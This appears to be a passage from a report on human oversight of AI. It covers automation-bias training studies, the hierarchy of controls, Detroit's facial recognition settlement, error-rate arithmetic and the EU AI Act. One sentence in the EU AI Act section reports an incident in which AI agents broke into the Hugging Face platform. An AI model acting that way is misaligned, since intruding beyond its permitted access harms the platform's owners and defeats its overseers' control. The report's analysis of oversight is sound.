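| Vicente and Matute, experiment 1 | "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% errors when the AI was wrong, against 29% | No sign of an increase | Randomised; 175 students in three groups; artificial task |
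| Vicente and Matute, experiment 2 | General warning about AI errors | About 17%, against 30% | No sign of an increase | Randomised; 198 people; artificial task |
| Vicente and Matute, experiment 3 | The same general warning | 32%, against 35% (no reliable difference) | No sign of an increase | Randomised; 243 people in three groups; artificial task |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop with practice | 52% of poor prompts accepted, against 67%; more follow-up questions | No reliable increase in rejected good prompts | Whole classes, not randomised; 116 pupils |
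| Stringham and colleagues | A model's failure patterns | 18 of 20 people predicted failures better | Not measured separately | Before and after, no control group; 20 people |
| Kahn and colleagues | Military education, including AI | Fewer changes of answer after advice; cause unclear | Unclear | Two existing groups, tested three years apart |
| Recchia and colleagues | Reading arguments for both answers (a task step, not training) | More accurate when the model was wrong | Possible increase, since there was no overall gain | Randomised; 192 people |

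The more promising interventions helped people judge which outputs to accept. Clerc's pupils practised judging whether an answer met their needs, Stringham's participants learned which subjects gave the model trouble, and Chiang and Yin's warning concerned a particular kind of data. Puppart and Aru's text and Peters and Scharlau's call for scepticism gave people reasons to trust AI less in general. Someone who cannot tell which outputs are wrong can only accept more or fewer outputs overall, and so will either accept more wrong ones or reject more correct ones.

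The length of the training explains much less. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text reportedly reduced both kinds of error, while physicians with 20 hours of training still scored lower when given flawed advice. People seem to need enough skill in the underlying task to check an answer, which the Estonian students lacked. But skill is not sufficient. Participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment could classify the images almost perfectly without AI, yet they still followed its mistakes despite a warning.

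This explanation is tentative because the better results come partly from studies with weaker designs and easier tests. Asking a follow-up question or predicting that a model will fail is easier than rejecting a plausible wrong answer during real work. The randomised experiments that measured acceptance of wrong answers tested only short texts and warnings, so nobody knows whether a practical workshop would have reduced it more.

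None of these studies randomly assigned professionals to practise with the failures of a system they use and then compared both their over-reliance and their under-reliance with those of untrained colleagues. The evidence for that kind of training still comes mainly from the simulator experiments.

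## Ranking the possible fixes

After investigating a failure, an organisation usually has several fixes to choose from, including training. It can rank them by placing each on the hierarchy of controls, estimating how many errors each would stop, and then weighing their cost, speed and side effects. The hierarchy alone is not enough, because a badly designed technical limit can do less good than a well-designed training course.

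### Would it work without the overseer?

The test for a fix's level is whether it would still work if the overseer were tired or absent. The block on untested types of scan would still work, because the software withholds the score however alert the radiologist is. A course on the software's weaknesses fails the test because it helps only if the radiologist remembers it and applies it to the scan.

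Some fixes work when the overseer is absent but not when the overseer is tired. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* gives the example of prescribing software that holds each prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, and classes this as an engineering control. The prescription waits if the pharmacist is away, but a tired pharmacist may approve a wrong dose, which the software will then release. Classifying the two parts of such a fix separately helps, because the software guarantees a check but the quality of that check still depends on the pharmacist. Approval buttons for AI agents have the same weakness.

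Fixes also differ in whether anyone has to choose to use them. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two kinds of hospital equipment. Syringes with retractable needles protect every nurse once the hospital has removed the old syringes. Mechanical lifts for moving patients protect staff from back strain only if staff decide to use them. An optional panel that explains the AI's score is like the lift, because a radiologist in a hurry can leave it closed.

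### The Detroit settlement

A legal settlement in Detroit provides a longer list of fixes to practise ranking. Police there use facial recognition software, which compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns possible matches. Examiners in an intelligence unit review the matches and may send one to a detective as a lead. The detective is a human overseer, responsible for finding out whether the match is the right person.

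Facial recognition software wrongly matched Robert Williams to a suspect in a 2018 theft from a Detroit shop. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, police then showed six photographs to an employee who had seen the surveillance video but had not been present at the theft. The employee picked Williams. The city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change how police use the technology (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

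The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers represented Williams, explains why the line-up failed to expose the error. The software had already searched for a face that resembled the one in the video, so a witness who is asked which photograph looks like the thief will tend to choose the same face, whether or not that person is guilty. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup". The witness repeated the software's comparison and added no independent evidence.

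The table applies the test to the main terms of the settlement.

| Term | What happens if the people involved are tired, careless or absent? | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Searches only with still images, and only for violent crimes and the most serious home invasions | Nothing in the terms makes the software refuse other searches, so staff must reject them | Removes some uses of the AI, but through an administrative control |
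| No arrest based only on a match, or on a match and a line-up | Somebody must find further evidence and judge whether it is independent | Administrative |
| No photo line-up until a supervisor confirms that there is independent evidence against the suspect | A careless supervisor may accept weak evidence | Administrative |
| An officer who does not know who the suspect is shows the photographs one at a time | The officer cannot give away the answer, but somebody must arrange this | Administrative, though less dependent on care |
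| A second examiner and a supervisor approve each lead, and two commanding officers approve each arrest | Without a signature the arrest should wait, but a tired commander can sign | Administrative |
| Warnings and details of image quality in every lead report | The detective must read them and act on them | Administrative |
| Training for officers and detectives | They must remember and apply it | Administrative |
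| Audit of earlier cases | It can find past errors but does not block new ones | Administrative |
| Passwords and restricted accounts | They work without anyone's attention | Engineering, but they do not check matches |

Almost every term is an administrative control, so the levels barely distinguish them, though the terms work quite differently. The most valuable is probably the requirement for independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records, because those sources are unlikely to repeat the software's mistake. A commander's signature adds less if the commander reads only the detective's summary.

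Examiners must record in the lead report how many other photographs of the matched person the database contains. This entry is also more useful than a general warning, because if the software matched one photograph of a man but not four others of him, the detective has a specific reason to doubt the match.

The training covers similar details. Detectives in units that use the technology learn how a search works, how lighting, angle and image quality affect it, and that studies have found it less accurate for people with darker skin. Like the more promising interventions in the AI experiments, this teaches people which outputs deserve more suspicion. The intelligence unit must also reject search requests from anyone who does not confirm completing the training.

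For the audit, the police department had 180 days to review cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a match came before an arrest or a warrant. The department had to tell the prosecutor about any case where no independent evidence supported the arrest. The audit could help people whom police had already wrongly arrested and show how often detectives had relied on the software alone.

A stronger settlement could have put some of these rules into software. For example, the department's system could block a warrant request from going to the prosecutor until somebody had attached the independent evidence and both approvals. Officers could still attach poor evidence, but nobody could skip the step by mistake.

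### What happened in Detroit afterwards

Detroit's police board had already banned arrests based on a match alone in 2019, and required a supervisor to approve each match. In February 2023, police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another incorrect match. The ACLU says that in each known Detroit case, police had put the matched person's photograph in a line-up. The old rule's wording let a detective treat the witness's choice as the additional evidence it required. The settlement forbids this, which is an improvement, although the rule stays on the same level of the hierarchy.

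The problem extends beyond Detroit. In a letter about police policy, the ACLU of Maryland wrote that in most known wrongful arrests of this kind, police had been warned not to rely on the match alone. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology, but a case in Kentucky fits its description. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on a man suing a Florence detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. He alleges that department policy allowed matches only as leads and that the detective failed to verify his identity. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, but the court has yet to decide whether the allegations are true.

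Detroit police have used facial recognition much less since the settlement. BridgeDetroit reports 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure is 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. Both the department and an ACLU lawyer credit the stricter rules, though bad publicity and three lawsuits may also have contributed. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* suggests that pressure for regulation may be turning facial recognition into a niche tool.

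These figures do not show whether detectives have become better at catching wrong matches. In 2020, about 69 of the 115 requests (60%) produced a possible match. In 2025, only one of the nine searches produced a lead. With a single lead in a year, a wrongful arrest would be unlikely even if detectives ignored all the rules about checking matches. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had completed the audit, but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. It also has no data on how many searches have led to an arrest or a conviction, so its figures do not show what it lost by searching less.

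The settlement's known benefit is therefore closer to elimination than to better oversight. The administrative controls made the software slower and riskier for officers to use, and they mostly stopped. This may not last, because the city's agreement not to weaken the rules runs for four years, and a later police chief could then ask the board to relax them.

### Estimating how many errors slip through

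The next step is to estimate what each fix would achieve. A simple formula is enough for a first comparison:

**errors that slip through = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The last term is the share of the AI's errors that overseers miss. Suppose the head-scan software processes 10,000 scans with an error rate of 2%, and radiologists catch 70% of its errors. The software makes 200 errors, and radiologists miss 60 of them. The table compares retraining the radiologists with switching to software that makes half as many errors.

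| Situation | AI errors | Catch rate | Errors that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| Retraining raises the catch rate | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Better software, same catch rate | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Better software, lower catch rate | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better software, much lower catch rate | 100 | 40% | 60 |

If nothing else changes, the better software ranks first. But its advantage over retraining disappears if the catch rate falls to 60%, and at 40% the hospital is no better off than before. These lower catch rates are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, but Bainbridge's argument about rare faults is one reason to expect some decline.

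The catch rate can also fall without anyone becoming less careful. Imagine that 140 of the original 200 errors are obvious and radiologists catch them all, but they miss the other 60, which are subtle. An update then removes 100 of the obvious errors. Radiologists now catch 40 of the remaining 100 errors, so their catch rate drops from 70% to 40%, and the 60 subtle errors still reach patients. The developer can truthfully advertise half as many errors, but the update has only removed ones that radiologists were already catching. A deployer should therefore ask which errors a new version removes as well as how many.

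Halving the share of errors that overseers miss prevents as many failures as halving the AI's error rate, because the formula multiplies the two. In this example, a training course would have to raise the catch rate from 70% to 85% to halve the misses. Cutting misses by about a third, as Skitka did by explaining automation bias, would reduce the 60 errors to 40, as the retraining row in the table shows. Radiologists may not improve as much as students in a simulator did, so it makes sense to calculate a pessimistic case too.

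The number of correct outputs that radiologists overturn needs a separate calculation. The software is right about 9,800 of the 10,000 scans. If a course raises the catch rate to 80% but also raises the share of correct outputs that radiologists overturn from 1% to 3%, it stops 20 more errors and adds 196 unnecessary overrides. That might be a good trade if an override means a second look at a healthy patient's scan, but a bad one if it means surgery. Errors also differ in severity, so a hospital should estimate missed bleeds and false alarms separately.

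How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often they miss the same errors as the first. If two radiologists each catch 70% of 200 errors and their misses are unrelated, 18 errors get through (200 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the second radiologist misses exactly what the first one missed, all 60 get through. Detroit's line-ups were close to this second case, because the witness was likely to make the same mistake as the software.

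### Cost, speed and new hazards

A fix that prevents fewer errors can still be the right one to start with. Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and the developer needs six months to halve the error rate. At the current catch rate, radiologists will miss 30 errors while the hospital waits. If the hospital can retrain them almost immediately and their catch rate rises to 80%, they will miss only 20. In that case, the hospital should do both, and set a date for the software change so that the temporary fix does not become the only one.

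The cost of preventing each error depends on how long a fix lasts. If the course costs $20,000 a year and prevents 20 errors, the hospital pays $1,000 for each error it prevents. A software change that costs $90,000 once and prevents 30 errors a year costs $3,000 per error in the first year. After five years it has prevented 150 errors at $600 each, while the course still costs $1,000 per error. This assumes that the software change needs no maintenance and keeps preventing 30 errors a year, and that the effect of the course lasts until the next one.

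A higher-ranked fix can create new hazards that cancel much of its benefit. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 scans are of a type that the software gets wrong 12% of the time. It makes 60 errors on them, and radiologists miss 18. If the hospital blocks the score for these scans, those 18 errors disappear, but radiologists reading unaided will make their own. At an unaided error rate of 3%, they make 15, so the block prevents only three errors overall.

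In general, removing the AI from a group of cases reduces errors only if people working alone are wrong less often than the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors they would miss. Here the threshold is 12% × 30%, or 3.6%. The calculation leaves out mistakes radiologists make when the software is right. Counting them would make the block look somewhat better.

### Evidence from workplace safety

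The ranking also needs evidence, and its broadest test is a review by Dyreborg and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a research network that publishes systematic reviews. They searched for studies published up to July 2015 that measured injuries at work or a close proxy, and analysed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised trials, covering 120 safety measures. They rated 32% of the evaluations as high quality and 42% as low.

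Some of their results are odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that injuries became less likely. If the confidence interval includes 1, chance could explain the result.

| Measure | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | Odds ratio 0.28 within a year (95% interval 0.10 to 0.75) in studies without randomisation; 0.72 (0.29 to 1.83) in randomised evidence | Strong, for a moderate effect |
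| Teaching to raise awareness | Odds ratio 0.90 within a year (0.56 to 1.46) | Limited, for no effect |
| Training in practical skills | No effect within a year in one study; a moderate effect after two years in another | Limited |
| Counselling and group discussion | Odds ratio 0.53 after one to three years (0.36 to 0.77) in studies without randomisation | Limited, for a strong effect |
| Administrative controls | Two studies, too few to estimate an effect | Insufficient |

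Dyreborg and colleagues conclude that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation also worked better than those aimed at individuals. Combinations of measures tended to do well if they included an engineering control. The reviewers found safety training ineffective on its own, but they stress that workers still need to learn how to do their jobs safely.

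The review therefore supports preferring technical barriers to teaching, but it does not confirm every level of the hierarchy. The reviewers counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so they could not test whether those two levels belong at the top. They also classified training separately from administrative controls. Administrative controls include human oversight, and the evidence on them was too limited to support any conclusion.

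Some of the advantage of engineering controls may come from better targeting. Many addressed one injury with a known cause, such as needle pricks in hospitals, while training courses often aimed to prevent injuries in general. Dyreborg and colleagues note that 44% of the evaluations they appraised looked at all types of injury together, which can hide a real effect on one type. A course about a particular weakness in an AI system might do better than the general courses in the review.

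A later search produced no clearer answer. For Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), researchers at RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published since 2015. They found support for specific measures in specific settings, but the evidence was too sparse and varied for general conclusions across industries. In one of the reviews, only three of 90 evaluations of safety training had measured accidents or injuries. Most measured things like what workers knew about safety, which does not show whether the training made anyone safer. The case against training is therefore partly a lack of good evidence about it.

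### Objections from healthcare

In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods question whether the hierarchy suits hospitals. They classified 42 safety measures planned by four teams in Britain's National Health Service that had looked for hazards before an accident happened. Thirty-five were administrative controls, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Looking for hazards in advance led to much the same kinds of fix as investigating accidents does.

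The 35 administrative measures had little in common. Only three were training, and others included longer hours for a ward pharmacist, twice-daily team briefings and a trolley that kept the equipment for treating sepsis in one place. Liberati and colleagues object that the hierarchy ranks fixes by type, regardless of quality. A lecture and a realistic group simulation both count as training, although they may have very different effects.

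This objection is correct, and it also applies to engineering controls. Uber's one-second braking delay needed no one's attention to work, but it left less time to avoid the crash. The best defence of the hierarchy is that it describes what to expect before anyone has examined a particular fix. Once an organisation has evidence about how much its own course or software limit achieves, that evidence should count for more than the fix's place in the hierarchy. IHI's version partly reflects this by grading simulation training above ordinary training.

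Liberati and colleagues also argue that a fix has to suit the hazard. If staff make a mistake because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. They cite the safety specialist Fred Manuele, who proposed using the hierarchy within a wider decision process that considers the cause. For AI oversight, the investigation into whether the overseer could have caught the error should provide information about the cause.

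Their remaining objection is that success depends on things the hierarchy leaves out, such as support from managers and respected clinicians. This is true of fixes at every level. Software limits, for example, also fail if managers let staff switch them off. An organisation can expect less from any fix that nobody is willing to support and still consider the fixes in the same order.

The study is better evidence about what hospitals choose than about what works. Liberati and colleagues recorded the measures that teams planned but did not compare how much harm each type prevented. They cite other research in which training and better teamwork improved care. That research shows that low-ranked measures like these can succeed, but not how often they do.

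Critics of the ranking prefer an unranked list of safety strategies, like one by Charles Vincent and René Amalberti, from which an organisation picks whatever suits its circumstances. This avoids dismissing a good fix because of its label, but it gives a busy manager little reason to look beyond retraining, which is usually the easiest option to arrange. As a compromise, the critics mention using the levels of the ranking as prompts in a structured brainstorming session. Card and colleagues found that this helped people come up with more options, and more varied ones.

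### Whether the ranking holds for AI

None of these studies tested the hierarchy on AI failures. The case for applying it to AI is an inference from workplace safety and the experiments on automation bias. A barrier that does not need the overseer's attention should still help when the overseer's attention lapses.

The size of the benefit is harder to predict. A retractable needle works much the same way every time, but a technical control on an AI system may be another AI model that screens the first one's output. The second model makes errors of its own and may even miss the same errors as the first. To validate the ranking, researchers would need to measure how many errors get through before and after fixes at different levels, ideally across many deployers with similar systems.

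Existing lists of AI safeguards do not settle how to rank the fixes. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks published between 2023 and 2025 and sorts them by type into four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. These categories do not reflect how well a measure works, so the largest is not necessarily the most effective.

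The categories also do not match the levels of the hierarchy. The technical category includes systems that filter AI-generated content and systems that label it. A filter that blocks harmful output works even when nobody is watching, so it is an engineering control. A label protects only people who notice it and take it seriously, so it is an administrative control. Staged deployment, in which an organisation expands access to a system only after safety checks, is in the operational process category. It can be either kind of control, depending on whether software enforces the limit or a manager has to remember it.

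## Deciding who must make the change

An investigation may show that the head-scan software should give no score for certain scans, but a hospital cannot rewrite software it has bought. The organisation that investigates a failure often controls mainly the weaker fixes, so it may settle for retraining staff even when it has found that the software should change.

### What each party can change

The table divides the possible fixes between the developer, the deployer and the regulator.

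| Level | Developer | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Withdraw or disable the product | Stop using it, for some cases or all | Order its withdrawal or recall |
| Substitution | Improve the model or narrow its purpose | Buy another product, or give this one a smaller role | Set safety requirements for selling it |
| Engineering controls | Build limits into the product | Use the settings on offer, and add limits to its own software | Require built-in safeguards |
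| Administrative controls | Write instructions, warnings and training material | Change staffing, workload, review rules and training | Require competent overseers with authority |

Being unable to change an AI product is seldom a good reason for a deployer to stop at retraining staff, because the deployer can still limit how it uses the product. A hospital that cannot repair a model can usually stop using it for some or all scans, which is the highest level of the hierarchy. A police force can refuse to use facial recognition software to search for suspects in minor crimes, as Detroit agreed to do. Deployers can also put technical limits in software they run themselves, such as the system that sends warrant requests to a prosecutor.

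A developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, but it may not know, for example, that radiologists have only four minutes for each scan. It also has little reason to act while it can treat each miss as the customer's mistake, and incident records rarely show that a design was changed. A regulator can force a change that no single customer could obtain, as the US road-safety regulator did when its investigation led Tesla to recall cars over Autopilot. But the regulator depends on developers and deployers to tell it what went wrong.

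### How a deployer can press for a system change

A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The hospital could ask for a deadline by which the developer must investigate reported errors, and for advance notice of each update, including which kinds of error it removes. It could also ask for access to the logs and the right to switch off the score for chosen types of scan.

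Payment terms also affect who loses money while a fault remains. Suppose the hospital pays $120,000 a year and emergency scans make up 40% of its use. If the contract reduces the fee in proportion when the hospital suspends the software for those scans, the developer loses $48,000 a year until it corrects the fault. Without that term, the hospital pays the full fee for software it has partly switched off.

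After a failure, the hospital can send the developer an incident report. If the report says only that one radiologist missed one bleed, the developer can reply that the radiologist was careless. The hospital has a stronger case if it also put the scan into colleagues' ordinary queues, with the AI's low score shown to some and hidden from others, which it may have done already as part of its investigation. If seven of ten colleagues missed the bleed when they saw the score, and two of another ten missed it when they didn't, the score probably contributed. The samples are small, but the developer would find this result harder to dismiss than a single miss. Hospitals that use the same product can also pool their reports, because a fault that causes one miss a year at each of 30 hospitals is visible only to someone who sees the reports from all 30.

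Suspending the software protects patients while the developer works on a correction, provided that fewer errors get through when radiologists work alone than when they use it. Changing supplier is slower, and the new product will have weaknesses that nobody at the hospital knows about yet. Threatening to leave also puts little pressure on the developer if the hospital is a small customer or has no alternative. The argument for all these measures is based on the parties' incentives, not on studies of AI contracts, so a deployer should not assume that they will work quickly.

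### The order of measures in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act will give deployers some legal support. The Act bans some uses of AI outright and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI used in policing and hiring and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a page of its online edition of the Act, contains the rules on risk management for providers. Paragraph 5 requires them to ensure three things when they choose safety measures:

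- They must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible.
- Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for "risks that cannot be eliminated".
- They must give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

This list closely resembles the hierarchy of controls, with training at the bottom. The paragraph does not explicitly rank the steps, but control measures are for risks that design could not eliminate, so a provider cannot start with them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which would normally cover the head-scan software, already makes the order explicit by requiring manufacturers to follow almost the same three steps "in the following order of priority".

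The AI Act does not require providers to remove every risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have made them reduce risks through design "as far as possible", while the final text requires this only as far as "technically feasible" and accepts a remaining risk that is "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A queue of 60 scans, for example, is mostly the hospital's responsibility. But the provider must consider the context in which it expects people to use the system, so it should not design a display that takes ten minutes to interpret if it knows that radiologists have four.

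### What the Act requires for overseers

The Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A provider can therefore leave much of the work to a deployer such as a hospital.

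The article also names automation bias, requiring providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this wording and questions whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness. The experiments give good reason to raise this question, because explaining the bias to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors by about a third but did not reduce their omission errors. A provider that adds a paragraph on automation bias to its manual might satisfy a narrow reading of the article while doing little to reduce over-reliance.

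For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, two trained examiners can both mistake an innocent person for the suspect because the two look alike. The rule does not require evidence from another source, a requirement that was probably the most valuable part of the Detroit settlement.

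As originally worded, the Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, which would help keep records from disappearing before an investigation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable danger, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately to the provider, and then to the authorities. Suspending use and reporting incidents are therefore legal duties in some cases, as well as ways to put pressure on a developer.

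Article 26 also bars police from relying only on a match from a search of recorded images to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. Detroit's similar 2019 rule barred arrests based on a match alone, and detectives satisfied it by having a witness choose from a line-up.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, before most of these duties had taken effect. The amendments postponed Articles 9 and 14 without changing their wording. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including most medical software.

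| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Reporting and investigating serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Since August 2026, though its present effect is unclear |
| Risk management and design for oversight (Articles 9 and 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
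| Correcting systems that break the rules (Article 20) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assigning overseers, monitoring, reporting and suspending use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

AI literacy is the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the article, says the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

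The Act's duties are therefore taking effect in roughly the reverse of the order in Article 9. Deployers across the EU must already do something about their staff's knowledge of AI, while providers have until at least December 2027 to meet the Act's design requirements. Other laws fill part of the gap, as the medical device rules do for the head-scan software. But a company that buys hiring software today could truthfully say that a new staff course helps it comply with the AI Act, even if the developer has changed nothing.

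It is less clear whether providers must already report incidents under Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty for high-risk systems, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Other parts of the Act can also require reports. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

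The amendments may also weaken the order of measures for some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including those in Article 9. This may matter little for medical software, because the device rules set their own order of priority.

### Whether the order applies after an incident

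Article 9 binds only providers, so a hospital that responds to the missed bleed only by retraining the radiologist does not breach it. Article 26 does not require deployers to consider changing the system before retraining staff either.

Whether the order binds the developer after a failure depends on how the parts of Article 9 fit together. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life and evaluate those that emerge from data on its use, which suggests that the order applies after an incident as much as before the product goes on sale. But the order covers only measures against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended, and Article 9 treats risks that emerge later from data on its use as a separate group. On a literal reading, if reports showed that the software missed bleeds in patients with metal implants, the developer would have to evaluate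 the problem but could respond with only a warning.

That reading is probably too narrow. Once hospitals have reported the problem, it is a known risk, and the developer must include it in the next review of the system. The first step in the order also refers to all the risks the provider has identified and evaluated, and does not exclude those it discovered later. No provider can call automation bias unforeseeable, because Article 14 names it. No court has ruled on a breach of Article 9, because it does not apply yet.

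The provisions on failures do not rank design changes above warnings. Under the Commission's *Article 20*, a provider whose system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it "as appropriate". A design change can still be required indirectly. If the provider relied on a warning where a design change was technically feasible, the system may not comply with Article 9, and correcting it would then mean changing the design. But software can miss a bleed and still comply with the Act, for example if its error rate is no higher than the provider declared, and Article 20 then does not oblige the provider to change or withdraw it. The provider must still investigate the causes and inform the authorities if it learns that the software poses the kind of danger for which a hospital would have to suspend it.

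The Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to investigate a serious incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, but it does not rank the possible corrective actions. The provider must report the incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, so that a quick software update does not erase the evidence.

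These rules still apply when a human overseer makes a mistake. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is one in which the AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm. The missed bleed is a special case because, for medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients are reported under the medical device rules instead.

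The Act's high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new dates, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page gives different dates for these systems, so it is safer to rely on the regulation. The exemption for older systems gives developers a reason not to redesign an old product after an incident, because a redesign may require them to bring it fully into line with the Act, while sending customers a training video does not.

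Deployers have a similar reason for caution, because under Article 25 in its original wording, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that restricts which scans it sends to the software probably avoids this, but one that retrains the model itself might not.

Regulators can override some of these incentives. National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report under Article 73. For certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office does this instead. It can make a company's promised fix binding, reopen the case if the company breaks that commitment, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers do not cover medical devices or systems that police forces provide themselves.

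### The moral crumple zone

Legal duties affect who changes the system but do not decide who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She names this common outcome after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

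One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators misread the situation and took much of the blame. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had to take over, which is close to what Bainbridge had warned about. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had helped create the conditions for them.

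The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching her phone, so she was not merely a scapegoat. Only she was held criminally responsible, but Uber's fixes went well beyond the operator.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-documented accidents, so it cannot show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. But it does identify a danger in retraining. Sending an operator on a course implies that they lacked skill or knowledge, and once the hospital has recorded this, the developer can cite the record as evidence that the software was not the problem.

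### Whether oversight rules excuse flawed systems

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies also cause harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can adopt such an algorithm, point to the official who reviews each decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

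The economist Johannes Walter made a similar complaint when the privacy professionals' association IAPP interviewed him for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead. After a failure, investigators could then ask what evidence the agency had that anyone could do the official's job, instead of asking whether the official needs more training.

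The AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring safe design as well as oversight. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a high-risk system remains high-risk under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines even if a person is involved. A company therefore cannot escape the rules by adding a reviewer. But the Act does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A regulator could reasonably ask for that figure, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and Article 9 requires providers to test systems against measures and thresholds set in advance.

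There is a good case for keeping overseers and holding them responsible. In the earlier example, radiologists kept 140 of the software's 200 errors from reaching patients. A person can also notice a failure that nobody predicted, whereas a technical limit usually covers only the problems its designers thought of. Skill makes a difference, as in the coding experiment, where advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did. But even a skilled reviewer is of little use without the power to stop the system.

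People affected by a decision also need someone who can explain it and reverse it. Robert Williams could not contest the match with the facial recognition system that linked him to a theft, but a detective could have checked where he was at the time. Detectives would have less reason to check if they were never held responsible for relying on a match. Responsibility is even clearer for the lawyers who filed invented citations, because they could have looked up each citation, had the authority to remove it, and signed the filing.

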